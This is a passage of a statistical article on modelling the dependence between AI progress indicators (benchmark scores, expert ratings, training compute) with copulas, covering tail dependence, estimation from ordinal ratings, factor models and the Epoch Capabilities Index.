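3. Read each percentile off the indicator's own distribution. For the pass rate and compute, take the value at that percentile. For the rating, see which cut points the percentile falls between: up to 0.15 is level 2 or below, from 0.15 to 0.50 is level 3, and anything higher is level 4 or above.

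When all the correlations equal the same number r, and r is not negative, there is an easy way to do the first step. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which models the errors of language models with a Gaussian copula, writes it in essentially this form:

Zⱼ = √r × M + √(1 − r) × Eⱼ

M is a standard normal draw that all the indicators share, and each Eⱼ is a separate draw for one indicator. Suppose r = 0.6, the shared draw is 0.5, and the separate draws are 0.9 for the pass rate, −0.8 for the rating and 0.3 for compute. The three Z values are then 0.96, −0.12 and 0.58, at the 83rd, 45th and 72nd percentiles. At those percentiles of the indicators' individual forecasts, the best pass rate is 76%, the rating is level 3, and the training run took 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Repeating this process thousands of times produces the joint forecast.

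In this example a programmer could skip the percentiles, because all three marginals come from normal variables. The percentiles become useful when a marginal has some other shape. If the forecaster used a beta distribution for the pass rate instead of a logit-normal one, only the last step in computing the pass rate would change.

That convenience requires the dependence to stay the same when the marginals change. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) provides a small test, in which different prompts made language models refuse more or fewer factual questions. Averaged over five models, the standard deviation of the refusal rate was 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for an index of the rank correlation between refusing a question and getting it wrong. So the dependence was fairly stable while a marginal changed a lot. But the test used the same models and benchmark throughout.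 Several years of AI progress could easily change the relation between compute and benchmark scores, just as OpenAI's shift to reasoning models changed the relation between perplexity and benchmark scores.

The copula's correlations apply to the latent normal variables, not to the indicators in their original units. With r = 0.6, the logit of the pass rate has a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of compute but only 0.48 with compute in FLOP, because a few very large training runs dominate the correlation in FLOP. The correlations also have to be compatible with each other. If the pass rate has a correlation of 0.9 with both compute and the rating, the correlation between compute and the rating must be at least 0.62. A forecaster who asks three experts for one correlation each can easily end up with an incompatible set.

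### The chance that all three are high

With the copula in place, the illustrative forecast can give the probability that all three indicators exceed their medians: a pass rate above 60%, a rating of 4 or above, and more than 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. For two indicators with latent correlation r, a standard result for normal variables is

P(both above their medians) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π)

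The formula for three follows by counting. Call the two-indicator probability P₂, and let p be the probability that all three are above. By symmetry, p is also the probability that all three are below. The chance that at least one is below is therefore 3/2 − 3P₂ + p: add the three single probabilities, subtract the three pairs, and add back the triple. It is also 1 − p, since at least one is below unless all are above. Solving for p gives

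p = 1/8 + 3 arcsin(r) / (4π)

| Latent correlation r | All three above their medians | All three below | Some above, some below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Someone who multiplied the three probabilities would report 12.5%, less than half the figure for r = 0.6. An agency that will act if any one of the three thresholds is passed would instead overestimate its chance of acting if it assumed independence, because the chance of at least one is 87.5% under independence but 72% at r = 0.6. In the earlier example, P(A and B) was 0.4, which requires a latent correlation of 0.81 under the formula for two indicators.

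Other thresholds usually require simulation, which estimates the probability as the share of draws in which the event happens. With 100,000 draws, the standard error of a probability near 0.28 is about 0.14 percentage points, much smaller than the effect of not knowing r.

Forecasters could instead count how often the joint event happened in past data. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* compares its copula with this method, on samples as small as 20 games. A joint event may never occur in so few games, so the comparison adds one success and one failure to the count to avoid predicting that the event is impossible. An event with no occurrences in 20 games then gets a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, whether the values nearly reached the thresholds in every game or never came close. A copula can give these cases different probabilities because it uses the values themselves,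 not just whether they passed the thresholds. However, its estimate depends on the copula having the right form.

### What news about compute would change

Suppose a reliable report puts training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one standard deviation above the median. Under a Gaussian copula, the latent variable for any other indicator then has a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1 − r², where r is its correlation with the latent variable for compute. For r = 0.6, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8.

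The median pass rate rises from 60% to 71% (0.405 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.885 on the logit scale), and the 80% interval moves from 35–81% to 52–85%. The chance of a rating of level 4 or above rises from 50% to 77%, which is Φ(0.75), the probability that a normal variable with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8 is positive. The chance of level 3 falls from 35% to 21%, and the chance of level 2 or below falls from 15% to 2%.

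These revisions depend heavily on the chosen correlation. At r = 0.3 the same report would raise the median pass rate only to 66% and the chance of level 4 or above to 62%. At r = 0.9 the figures would be 75% and 98%.

If the best pass rate then turns out to be 60%, its original median, the chance of level 4 or above drops from 77% to 69%. It stays above 50% because compute was high, but it falls because the ordinary benchmark result suggests that the extra compute improved capability less than expected. Working this out by intuition would be difficult even with only three indicators.

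*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) applies nearly the same calculation to benchmarks that a model has not been run on. It treats the scores as a multivariate normal distribution, runs a new model on a few well-chosen benchmarks, and uses those scores and the correlations between benchmarks to predict the rest. One of its datasets has 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine public leaderboards, and another has 5,452 models and 57 subjects of a single knowledge test. Datasets of this size are possible because every column is a benchmark score. The method predicts a model's scores at the time of testing, so it doesn't need to forecast how they will change.

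### Extreme values

In a Gaussian copula, the dependence between indicators fades among extreme values unless the correlation is 1. This matters for forecasts of very fast or very slow progress. At r = 0.6, if compute is in the top half of its distribution, the pass rate has a 70% chance of being in the top half of its own. If compute is in its top 1%, the chance that the pass rate is also in its top 1% is 19%, and for the top 0.1% it is 9%.

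Statisticians measure this with the coefficient of tail dependence, the limit that such a conditional probability approaches at ever higher percentiles:

λ = lim P(U₁ > u given U₂ > u) as u → 1

For a Gaussian copula λ is 0. The t copula has the same correlations but a positive λ. To simulate it, draw the correlated normal variables as before, divide all of them by the same random positive number, and turn the results into percentiles with the t distribution. The divisor is √(W/ν), where W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. It is usually close to 1, but sometimes it is small, and then every indicator moves further from its median at once. With fewer degrees of freedom this happens more often. The tail dependence is

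λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r)))

where T is the distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.6 and ν = 4, λ is 0.31.

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change whether a value is above or below zero, so the chance that all three indicators exceed their medians is 28% under both copulas. Under the t copula, the news about compute again raises the median pass rate to 71%, and it raises the chance of level 4 or above to 78% instead of 77%. A forecaster who mostly cares about ordinary outcomes can ignore the difference between the copulas.

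Finance offers evidence that the choice of copula can matter for extreme outcomes. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) counts the days on which several of thirteen cryptocurrency assets each had a loss in the worst 5% of their own record. A Gaussian copula with the same correlations overestimates the probability that a few assets crash together, but underestimates it for more than about four. Markets have panics that hit every asset on the same day. It is unclear whether AI indicators have an equivalent, though a long halt in frontier training or a sudden advance in training methods is a plausible candidate.

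The t copula treats both directions alike, which may be wrong for AI. A shortage of chips could hold back every indicator together, while the largest gains might come from separate advances that raise one indicator and leave the others alone. Clayton and Gumbel copulas allow for such asymmetry. They belong to the Archimedean family, whose members combine the percentiles through a single one-variable function. For two indicators:

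- Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with tail dependence only among low values
- Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with tail dependence only among high values

The next table gives the chance that the pass rate is in the top fraction of its distribution when compute is in the same top fraction of its own. All four copulas have the same overall strength of dependence, with a Kendall's tau of 0.41. Kendall's tau is the probability that two random futures rank in the same order on both indicators minus the probability that they rank in opposite orders.

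| Top part | Gaussian | t, 4 degrees of freedom | Gumbel | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 39% | 45% | 53% | 21% |
| 1% | 19% | 35% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 32% | 49% | 0.2% |

Half of all futures fall in the first row, where the copulas give almost the same result. Data on typical outcomes would therefore be little help in determining which column is right for the bottom rows, where the results differ by a factor of more than 200. For very low values, the Clayton copula goes from having the weakest dependence to the strongest, with a tail dependence of 0.61.

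Tail dependence needs more care with a rating, because a coarse scale has no extreme values to observe. The top group in the illustrative forecast, level 4 or above, covers half the distribution. For this group, the t copula can give a weaker link than the Gaussian copula. If compute is in its top 1%, the chance of level 4 or above is 97% under the Gaussian copula but 91% under the t copula. Under the t copula, an extreme compute value is more likely when the shared divisor is small, and a small divisor also pushes the rating further from its median, though not necessarily upwards. Pan and Joe still consider asymmetric families useful for ratings, because these families give a model more ways to fit the levels that do occur.

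For joining a continuous variable to an ordinal one, Pan and Joe also suggest starting with the Gaussian copula. They then suggest trying the Gumbel copula and its mirror image if one tail looks stronger, the Frank or Plackett copula if both tails look weaker than Gaussian, and the t copula if both look stronger. In their theoretical comparisons, the Gaussian and t copulas matched perfectly or almost perfectly when the rating followed a probit or logit model and the continuous variable was normal. The illustrative forecast meets these conditions, but only because its author assumed an ordered-probit rating and log-normal compute. The simple families could fail when, for example, the continuous variable was much more spread out at some rating levels than at others.

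### Different dependence for each pair

A basic Archimedean copula for three or more indicators has one parameter, so every pair has the same dependence. Gaussian and t copulas let the correlation differ between pairs, but every pair still has the same type of dependence, and a t copula uses the same degrees of freedom, ν, for all of them. Vine copulas remove this restriction by building the joint distribution out of two-variable copulas, which can be of different types.

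For the three indicators, a forecaster could build a vine with compute at its centre. One copula links compute with the pass rate, another links compute with the rating, and a third links the pass rate with the rating among futures with the same compute. If all three latent correlations are 0.6 and every copula is Gaussian, the third has a correlation of (0.6 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.375, and the vine reproduces the ordinary Gaussian copula. But the forecaster could instead use a Gumbel copula for compute and the pass rate without changing the other two.

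Each pair of indicators needs its own copula, so three indicators need three copulas and ten need 45. Each copula has a family to choose and at least one parameter to set. Modellers usually assume that the conditional copulas are the same at every value of the conditioning variable. If that variable is compute, this would mean that benchmarks and ratings agree equally well at 10²⁵ FLOP and at 10²⁷. Current data probably can't justify so many separate choices.

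### Copulas in work on AI

The closest work to a general proposal comes from risk analysis. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends copulas for estimating how failures spread through a business that uses AI at several stages. In its example, a Gaussian copula links a delivery company's demand forecast error, warehouse picking time and final delivery time. Using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63.

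Perrier assumed these inputs, including a chance of around 2% that the AI fails badly at a stage, instead of estimating them from AI systems. His results therefore demonstrate the method but are not evidence about AI risk. He names the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as options, but his results compare levels of AI use under one copula, so they don't isolate the effect of the dependence. In a second simulation, which replaced the copula with a chain of discrete states such as "minor failure", full use of AI raised the chance of a large total from 4% to 11%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the thresholds and inputs were different, but the choice of model deserves as much scrutiny as the inputs.

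*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supports the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has correlated inputs. It estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding of the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models starts when AI saturates a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close several gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The times for most gaps have log-normal distributions, and the simulation draws them with a positive correlation, on the grounds that the difficulties are probably related. The description of the method doesn't give the correlation's value or mention a copula, but if the simulation draws correlated normal variables and converts them to log-normal ones, it is using a Gaussian copula.

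The correlation between gaps can affect even the median. Lifland's estimate for working without feedback has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, and his estimate for cost and speed has a median of 6.9 months and an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. The median of their sum would be about 13 months if the two gaps were perfectly correlated and about 19 months if they were independent, because independence gives two separate chances of a very long delay. The mean of the sum is the same in both cases. In this kind of model, a stronger correlation therefore makes the median date earlier, but it also makes it more likely that every gap is long.

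The gaps are quantities inside a forecast, so they can't be checked against data as published indicators can. In a disclaimer from December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and the correlation seems to be one of those judgments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which succeeded the forecast, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did.

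Researchers have more data on whether different language models fail on the same questions, and they have fitted copulas to that data and checked them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the 330 problems that every model had attempted. A Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which should model joint failures better, predicted only 2.6%.

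Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on some problems for a shared reason that can't be found by comparing models two at a time. Correlations between pairs do not, in general, determine how often three or more things happen together. For instance, if you toss two fair coins and place a third heads up exactly when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, but all three are heads a quarter of the time instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

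The gap that Chen found rests on 17 problems, with a 95% interval for the true rate of 3.0% to 8.1%. Both predictions are slightly below that interval. His estimated correlations also could not all hold at once, and adjusting them lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the Gaussian prediction somewhat too low. Problems with a wrong official answer could produce the same pattern. Even so, the result suggests that if some event could stop progress on every indicator in a joint forecast at once, it may be better to give that event its own probability and its own forecast than to rely on a higher r to account for it.

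Modelling dependence does not always help, however. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) chooses which language models to call so that at least one is likely to answer correctly. It ranks the models by how many sample questions each one gets right that the earlier ones missed, which accounts for shared failures without a copula. A more elaborate version also corrects each estimated chance of joint failure for dependence. Kasa and colleagues used a validation test to decide whether to apply this correction, and the result was usually to leave it out. A whole group of models rarely misses the same question, so the estimated correction was noisy and could make the system call more models than it needed.

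No published copula seems to join benchmark scores, expert ratings and training compute for frontier systems, although an obscure one may exist. A likely reason is the lack of overlapping data. Few systems in Costa's sample have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, because none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon and 19 of the 27 closed ones have no compute estimate. The OECD's ratings do not cover individual systems. For now, a forecaster who wants to use a copula has to choose the correlations largely by judgement, and should at least publish the results for several values of r.

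## How is a copula estimated when some indicators are ratings?

If evaluators have measured the same systems on several indicators, forecasters can estimate the copula's correlations instead of choosing them by judgement. This is fairly easy for continuous indicators. Forecasters can rank the systems on each indicator, convert the ranks to percentiles and then to normal scores, and calculate the correlations between the scores. If the systems date from different years, part of each correlation reflects a shared upward trend, so forecasters need to remove the trend first.

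Ratings are harder to use because many systems share a level, and nobody knows their order within it.

### What a table of ratings leaves open

Suppose a panel rates 100 systems for language and for problem solving, and gives every system a 3 or a 4 on each scale:

| | Problem solving: 3 | Problem solving: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language: 3 | 35 | 15 |
| Language: 4 | 15 | 35 |

Half of the systems are at level 3 on each scale, so Sklar's theorem fixes the copula at only one interior point, C(0.5, 0.5) = 0.35, which is the share of systems with a 3 on both scales. Many copulas have this value at that point.

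*A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) shows how far apart such copulas can be. Its bounds are easiest to follow through Kendall's tau. If we treat the shares in the table as exact and draw two systems at random, the chance that one has the higher rating on both scales is 2 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.245, and the chance that each is higher on one scale is 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.045. The ratings therefore have a tau of 0.245 − 0.045 = 0.20. In the other 71% of pairs, the systems tie on at least one scale.

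The copula describes the underlying percentiles, which never tie. If every tied pair had the same underlying order on both scales, tau would be 0.20 + 0.71 = 0.91. If every tied pair had opposite orders, tau would be 0.20 − 0.71 = −0.51. Every value between these two is the tau of some copula that fits the table.

With two levels on each scale, this range always covers at least half of the possible values from −1 to 1. Finer scales narrow it. For two independent ratings, the formulas give a range of −0.75 to 0.75 with two equally common levels, and −0.36 to 0.36 with five. Ratings can be independent even when the underlying percentiles are not. In one of Genest and Neslehova's examples, the copula gives both indicators the same percentile half of the time and opposite percentiles the other half. If each scale splits at the median, the ratings are independent.

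Copulas are still valid for ratings, but recovering a copula from ratings is difficult. A forecaster who has already chosen a copula can simulate ratings from it, and Genest and Neslehova recommend such models for simulations and robustness studies.

### Rank correlations with ties

For ratings, tau depends on the marginal distributions as well as on the copula, so converting it to a latent correlation with the formula for continuous indicators usually gives too low a value. With a Gaussian copula, that formula is r = sin(πτ/2), which gives r = 0.31 for a tau of 0.20. The result is too low for ratings because tied pairs pull tau towards zero. Two ratings with two levels each that always agree have a tau of only 0.5 if the levels are equally common, and 0.18 if 90% of the systems are at one level.

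Genest and Neslehova measured the resulting bias by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 pairs of counts, with averages of 1 and 2, from a Clayton copula with θ = 2. The average estimate of θ was 2.04 from the underlying continuous values and 1.26 from the counts. Breaking the ties at random gave 1.27, and two standard corrections for ties gave 4.36 and 2.21. The second correction was reasonably accurate here, but it is also biased in general.

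Converting tied ranks to normal scores does not work either. *Extending the rank likelihood for semiparametric copula estimation* (Hoff, 2008) considers a continuous variable and a binary one with equally common levels. The correlation between their normal scores is about 20% below the true latent correlation, and a larger sample does not reduce the gap.

### Polychoric and polyserial correlation

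Statisticians usually assume that a latent normal variable underlies each rating, as in the ordered-probit model, and estimate the correlation between the latent variables. They call this the polychoric correlation for two ratings and the polyserial correlation for a rating and a continuous indicator. Both are parameters of a Gaussian copula.

The calculation usually has two steps. The first computes the cut points from the share of systems at or below each level, κₖ = Φ⁻¹(share at level k or below). The second estimates r as the value that makes the observed combinations of ratings most probable.

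In the panel's table, both cut points are 0 and the share is 0.35, so the earlier formula for two medians gives r = 0.59. A Gaussian copula with this correlation has a tau of 0.40. The table alone is consistent with any tau from −0.51 to 0.91, so most of the apparent precision comes from assuming normality.

Quan, Booth and Wells (2018), in *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data*, get to the latent correlation from tau. They derive functions that give the tau, ties included, that each latent correlation would produce with given cut points. Because tau always rises with r, only one correlation matches the observed value. For two ratings with two levels each, the function is

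τ = 2 × (P(both at the lower level) − P(first at the lower level) × P(second at the lower level))

A tau of 0.20 then means that both indicators are at the lower level with probability 0.35. This again gives r = 0.59, almost twice the result of the formula for continuous indicators.

For a rating Y and a continuous indicator such as compute, let z be a system's normal score on compute. The probability of level k is

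P(Y = k given z) = Φ((κₖ − rz)/√(1 − r²)) − Φ((κₖ₋₁ − rz)/√(1 − r²))

In the illustrative forecast, compute at z = 1 raised the chance of level 4 or above from 50% to 77% when r was 0.6. A panel rating of 4 or above for such a system therefore favours r = 0.6 over r = 0 by a factor of about 1.5. A rating of 2 or below would favour r = 0 by a factor of about 7. The polyserial correlation is the r that makes the full set of ratings most probable.

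These methods handle one pair of indicators at a time, so the correlations they produce may be incompatible with each other. They also need a cut point for every level, which is burdensome when a scale has many levels.

### Using only the order of the observations

Hoff developed a method that uses what he calls the extended rank likelihood to estimate all the correlations together. It doesn't need cut points or marginal distributions.

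Suppose four systems have ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. In the Gaussian copula model, a higher latent value never produces a lower rating. The system rated 2 must therefore have a lower latent value than both systems rated 3, and both of those must have lower latent values than the system rated 4. The latent values of the two systems rated 3 can be in either order. For a continuous indicator without ties, the observations determine the full order of the latent values.

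Let Z be the table of latent values, with a row for each system and a column for each indicator. Let D be the set of tables that agree with the observed order in every column, and let R be the matrix of latent correlations. The extended rank likelihood is the probability that Z is in D given R. It does not involve the marginal distributions, so a forecaster can estimate R from past systems and then combine R with separate forecasts for each indicator.

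This probability is hard to calculate directly. Hoff uses Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that repeatedly draws some of the unknown quantities given the current values of the others. It alternates between two steps:

1. Draw new latent values. For each entry, the current correlations and the system's latent values on the other indicators imply a normal distribution. The algorithm draws from the part of this distribution that lies above the latent values of all systems with a lower observation and below those of all systems with a higher one.
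2. Draw new correlations. The algorithm treats the latent values as ordinary normal data, draws a covariance matrix from its posterior distribution, and rescales it to a correlation matrix.

In the four-system example, suppose the current latent ratings of the level-2 and level-4 systems are −0.9 and 1.1. One of the level-3 systems has a latent compute value of 1, and the current correlation between rating and compute is 0.6. If these are the only two indicators, the algorithm draws that system's latent rating from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, cut off at −0.9 and 1.1.

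After an initial period, the matrices drawn in the second step approximate the posterior distribution of R, so the forecaster gets a range for every correlation. The correlations in each matrix are also compatible with each other.

Hoff applied the method to a survey of 1,002 working men in the United States. Income and number of children had no clear link in a regression that predicted income from the number of children and five other variables (p = 0.11), but they did in a regression that predicted the number of children from income and the same five variables (p = 0.01). The copula model replaces these regressions with one joint distribution, in which the number of children helps to predict income. Forecasters could get the same kind of conflict if they predict benchmark scores from compute in one regression and compute from benchmark scores in another.

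### Missing entries

When an entry is missing, the algorithm draws its latent value from the same normal distribution, but without the upper and lower limits. It makes a new draw in every round, so the results reflect the uncertainty about the missing value.

Filling in missing entries this way requires them to be missing at random, meaning that whether an entry is missing may depend on the observed values but, given those, not on the missing value itself. This assumption is reasonable in Hoff's survey, where 48% of the men had no entry for their parents' financial status, mainly because only half of the questionnaires asked about it. It is much more doubtful for training compute, since developers decide what to publish and may be most secretive about their largest runs. A system without a compute estimate also adds no direct evidence about how compute is related to other indicators, however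 many times the algorithm fills in a value.

A small extension of the method could use published upper bounds on training compute. If a developer states that a model took at most 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its latent value must be below those of all systems known to have used more. The algorithm could apply this limit even though the exact figure is missing.

### What the method gives up

The full probability of the data is the extended rank likelihood multiplied by the probability of the exact observations given their order. Hoff drops the second factor because it depends on the marginal distributions. If the indicators are continuous and nothing is known about their marginals, the ranks contain all the relevant information about the correlations. With ratings, the dropped factor may contain additional information about them, and Hoff could not say in general how much.

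*Bayesian Gaussian Copula Factor Models for Mixed Data* (Murray, Dunson and colleagues, 2011) uses simulations to measure how much accuracy is lost by using the extended rank likelihood. For ratings with five levels, the extended rank likelihood was about as accurate as a probit model whose assumptions were all true. For normally distributed continuous data, a model that assumed normality was sometimes substantially more accurate on one of the measures of error. The paper also proves that, if the copula is Gaussian, the estimated correlations converge to the true ones as observations accumulate, for nearly any mixture of ratings and continuous indicators.

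Using only ranks treats a tenfold difference in compute between neighbouring systems the same as a 10% difference. This discards information if compute is log-normal, but it also prevents a wrong assumption about a marginal distribution from distorting the correlations. That seems worthwhile for indicators as irregular as AI benchmarks, provided there are enough systems.

### Replacing the correlation matrix with a few factors

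A full correlation matrix for ten indicators has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 correlations. Murray and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that a few shared factors produce all the dependence. Written for latent variables with variance 1, the model is

Zⱼ = λⱼ₁M₁ + … + λⱼₖMₖ + √uⱼ × Eⱼ

M₁ to Mₖ are independent standard normal factors, Eⱼ affects only indicator j, and uⱼ is set so that the total variance is 1. The loadings λ specify how strongly each indicator depends on each factor. The correlation between two indicators is the sum, over all factors, of the products of their loadings. With a single factor and equal loadings of √r, the model becomes the formula with one shared draw used above to simulate a Gaussian copula. One-factor models of AI benchmarks use the same idea.

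| Model for ten indicators | Free parameters | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full correlation matrix | 45 | 0 |
| Three factors | 27 | 18 |
| Two factors | 19 | 26 |
| One factor | 10 | 35 |

With ten indicators, a two-factor model has 20 loadings. Different sets of loadings can give the same correlations, so modellers fix one loading at zero. A three-factor model has 30 loadings, and they fix three of them at zero. With only three indicators, using a single factor doesn't reduce the number of parameters, because there are three loadings and three correlations.

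Factors can also help with gaps in the data. Suppose no system has both a compute estimate and a time horizon, but many systems with one or the other also have scores on the same benchmarks. If we estimate a full correlation matrix, the data barely constrain the correlation between compute and time horizon. A one-factor model can use the benchmark scores to infer the loadings of compute and time horizon, then multiply them to estimate the correlation. This estimate can be wrong if one factor doesn't account for all the dependence among the indicators.

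Murray and colleagues applied their model to five indicators of political and economic risk in 62 countries. One indicator, the premium on black-market currency, was zero for 14 countries, so no simple transformation could make it normal. An earlier model that assumed normality anyway estimated the correlation between this premium and output per worker at −0.33. The copula model estimated it at −0.56, with a 95% interval of −0.73 to −0.40. Assuming a normal marginal distribution had made the correlation look much weaker. Even with nearly complete data for 62 countries, the copula estimate was still quite uncertain. Costa's sample has the same number of AI systems, but its data are far less complete.

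A wide normal prior on the loadings, meant to be uninformative, pushed the estimates towards perfect dependence, most strongly for an indicator with only two levels. Murray and colleagues recommend a prior that puts more weight on loadings near zero.

### Checking the fit

All of these estimates assume a particular copula family, usually the Gaussian. Pan and Joe propose two plots to check this assumption when one indicator is a rating and the other is continuous.

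To make a normal-score plot, they give every system a latent value within the range of its rating level, then plot these values against the normal scores of the continuous indicator. An elliptical cloud suggests that a simple copula family will fit, while a lopsided one suggests asymmetry or something more complicated. Because they generate the latent values with a Gaussian copula, the plot can reveal problems between levels but shows little about dependence within a level.

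The other check is a quantile–quantile plot for each level. If the continuous indicator is compute, the fitted copula implies a distribution of compute among systems at, say, level 3:

P(X ≤ x given level k) = (C(Gₖ, F(x)) − C(Gₖ₋₁, F(x))) / (Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁)

Here F is the distribution function of compute and Gₖ is the share of systems at level k or below. The plot compares the quantiles of this distribution with the observed compute of the systems at that level. If the copula fits, the points lie close to the diagonal.

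Pan and Joe tried this on data about 398 cars. A Gaussian copula fitted weight and number of cylinders well, because the average weights of the cylinder groups were about evenly spaced and weights varied by similar amounts within each group. Weight and region of origin were harder to fit, since the weights of American cars were more than twice as spread out as those of Japanese cars. An asymmetric copula fitted best but was still somewhat off for the Japanese cars. AI data could have the same problem if, for example, low-rated systems range from tiny models to failed models that used a lot of compute, while all the high-rated ones used a lot.

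They also measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood per observation that a model loses by using the wrong distribution. In their examples, a value below 0.003 usually meant a good fit and one above 0.01 a poor fit. With 1,000 observations, the size of their simulated datasets, a divergence of 0.01 adds up to a log-likelihood difference of about 10, which is strong evidence against the model. With 62 observations, the size of Costa's dataset, it adds up to only about 0.6, so the true model would typically make the data less than twice as probable as the wrong one, and a poor copula could easily go unnoticed.

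If no simple family fits, Pan and Joe suggest a nonparametric copula, which follows the data instead of a formula. It fitted all four of their simulated datasets closely, but with data on only a few dozen systems it would probably fit the noise too.

### When only two or three levels are in use

The OECD's ratings use only levels 2 and 3. They also cover a single date, so they contain no repeated observations from which to estimate a correlation over time or across systems. To estimate one, a panel would have to rate many systems, or rate the state of the art on many dates. Even then, a five-level scale would be much less informative than it looks if the panel used only two or three levels.

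The next table shows how much information about the latent correlation remains, compared with two continuous indicators. The figures follow from the latent normal model when the true correlation is close to zero.

| Levels in use | Pairs of systems with the same rating | Information kept: rating and compute | Information kept: two such ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, equally common | 20% | 90% | 80% |
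| Three, equally common | 33% | 79% | 63% |
| Two, equally common | 50% | 64% | 41% |
| Two, split 90% to 10% | 82% | 34% | 12% |

A five-level rating loses little precision if systems are spread across the scale. If 90% of them are at one level, it takes about 290 systems to estimate the correlation with compute as precisely as 100 systems would with a continuous measure. Such an uneven split could realistically occur, because a new level will at first contain only a few systems.

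Unused levels cause a different problem. If no system has reached level 4, the share at level 3 or below is 100%, so the estimated cut point between levels 3 and 4 is infinite and level 4 gets a probability of zero. Hoff's method avoids cut points, but if the forecaster uses the observed marginal distribution, it also predicts only levels that have already occurred. The probability of level 4 therefore has to come from judgement.

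A nearly empty level is little better than an empty one. In the car data, only four cars had three cylinders and three had five, so Pan and Joe merged these groups with larger ones. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but if the nearly empty level is the newest and highest one, merging also removes the evidence that forecasters care about most.

The data can't identify a copula family either when each of the two scales has only two levels. Once the marginals are fixed, the panel's table contains only one further number, the 0.35, which Gaussian, Clayton and Gumbel copulas can all match exactly. The three would give different joint probabilities if the panel later added a level 5.

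Coarse ratings are also poor control variables. Suppose compute and the pass rate are related only through the latent quality behind a rating. Murray and colleagues show that the two variables will still be dependent among systems with the same rating, because latent quality varies within a rating level. A forecaster who finds this dependence should not conclude that compute affects the pass rate other than through latent quality.

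A panel could recover some of the lost information by ranking the systems within each level. Raters may well agree that one level-3 system is better than another even if they disagree about where level 4 begins. Hoff's method could use these rankings directly, since it depends only on the order of the systems.

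## Can one capability score tie the indicators together?

A factor model needs many systems with results on overlapping sets of indicators. Among AI indicators, only benchmarks come close to this. Researchers have used benchmark results to give each AI model a single capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI. If one number accounted for everything that benchmarks, ratings and compute have in common, a forecaster could calculate all the correlations in a copula from how strongly each indicator correlates with that number.

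### The model behind the index

The ECI uses a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI researchers wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI explains in a plain-language account that models far below the difficulty all score close to zero (or to the guessing rate) and models far above it all score close to 100%, so a benchmark can separate only the models in between. A steeper slope narrows this range. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of capability with a slope of 1 and 1.1 units with a slope of 4.

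This is the IRT formula without a floor or ceiling, and it treats a whole benchmark as one question. The researchers used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight without adding any data. The capability score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are in the collection.

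The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program fits every C, D and α together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on large parameter values. It does not use release dates or training compute, so the formula has no built-in trend with either.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

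In the data that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5 and Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, have no test in common. Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the other two can be compared through it. The ECI scores in that data were 98 for Llama 2-7B, 126 for GPT-4o mini and 150 for GPT-5.

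A made-up example shows why having one model scored on both benchmarks is not enough to connect them. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1. An early model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 82%, so its capability is 1.5. On a new benchmark, the middle model scores 18% and a late model scores 82%. If the new benchmark's slope is 1, its difficulty is 3 and the late model's capability is 4.5. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is 2.25 and the late model's capability is 3.

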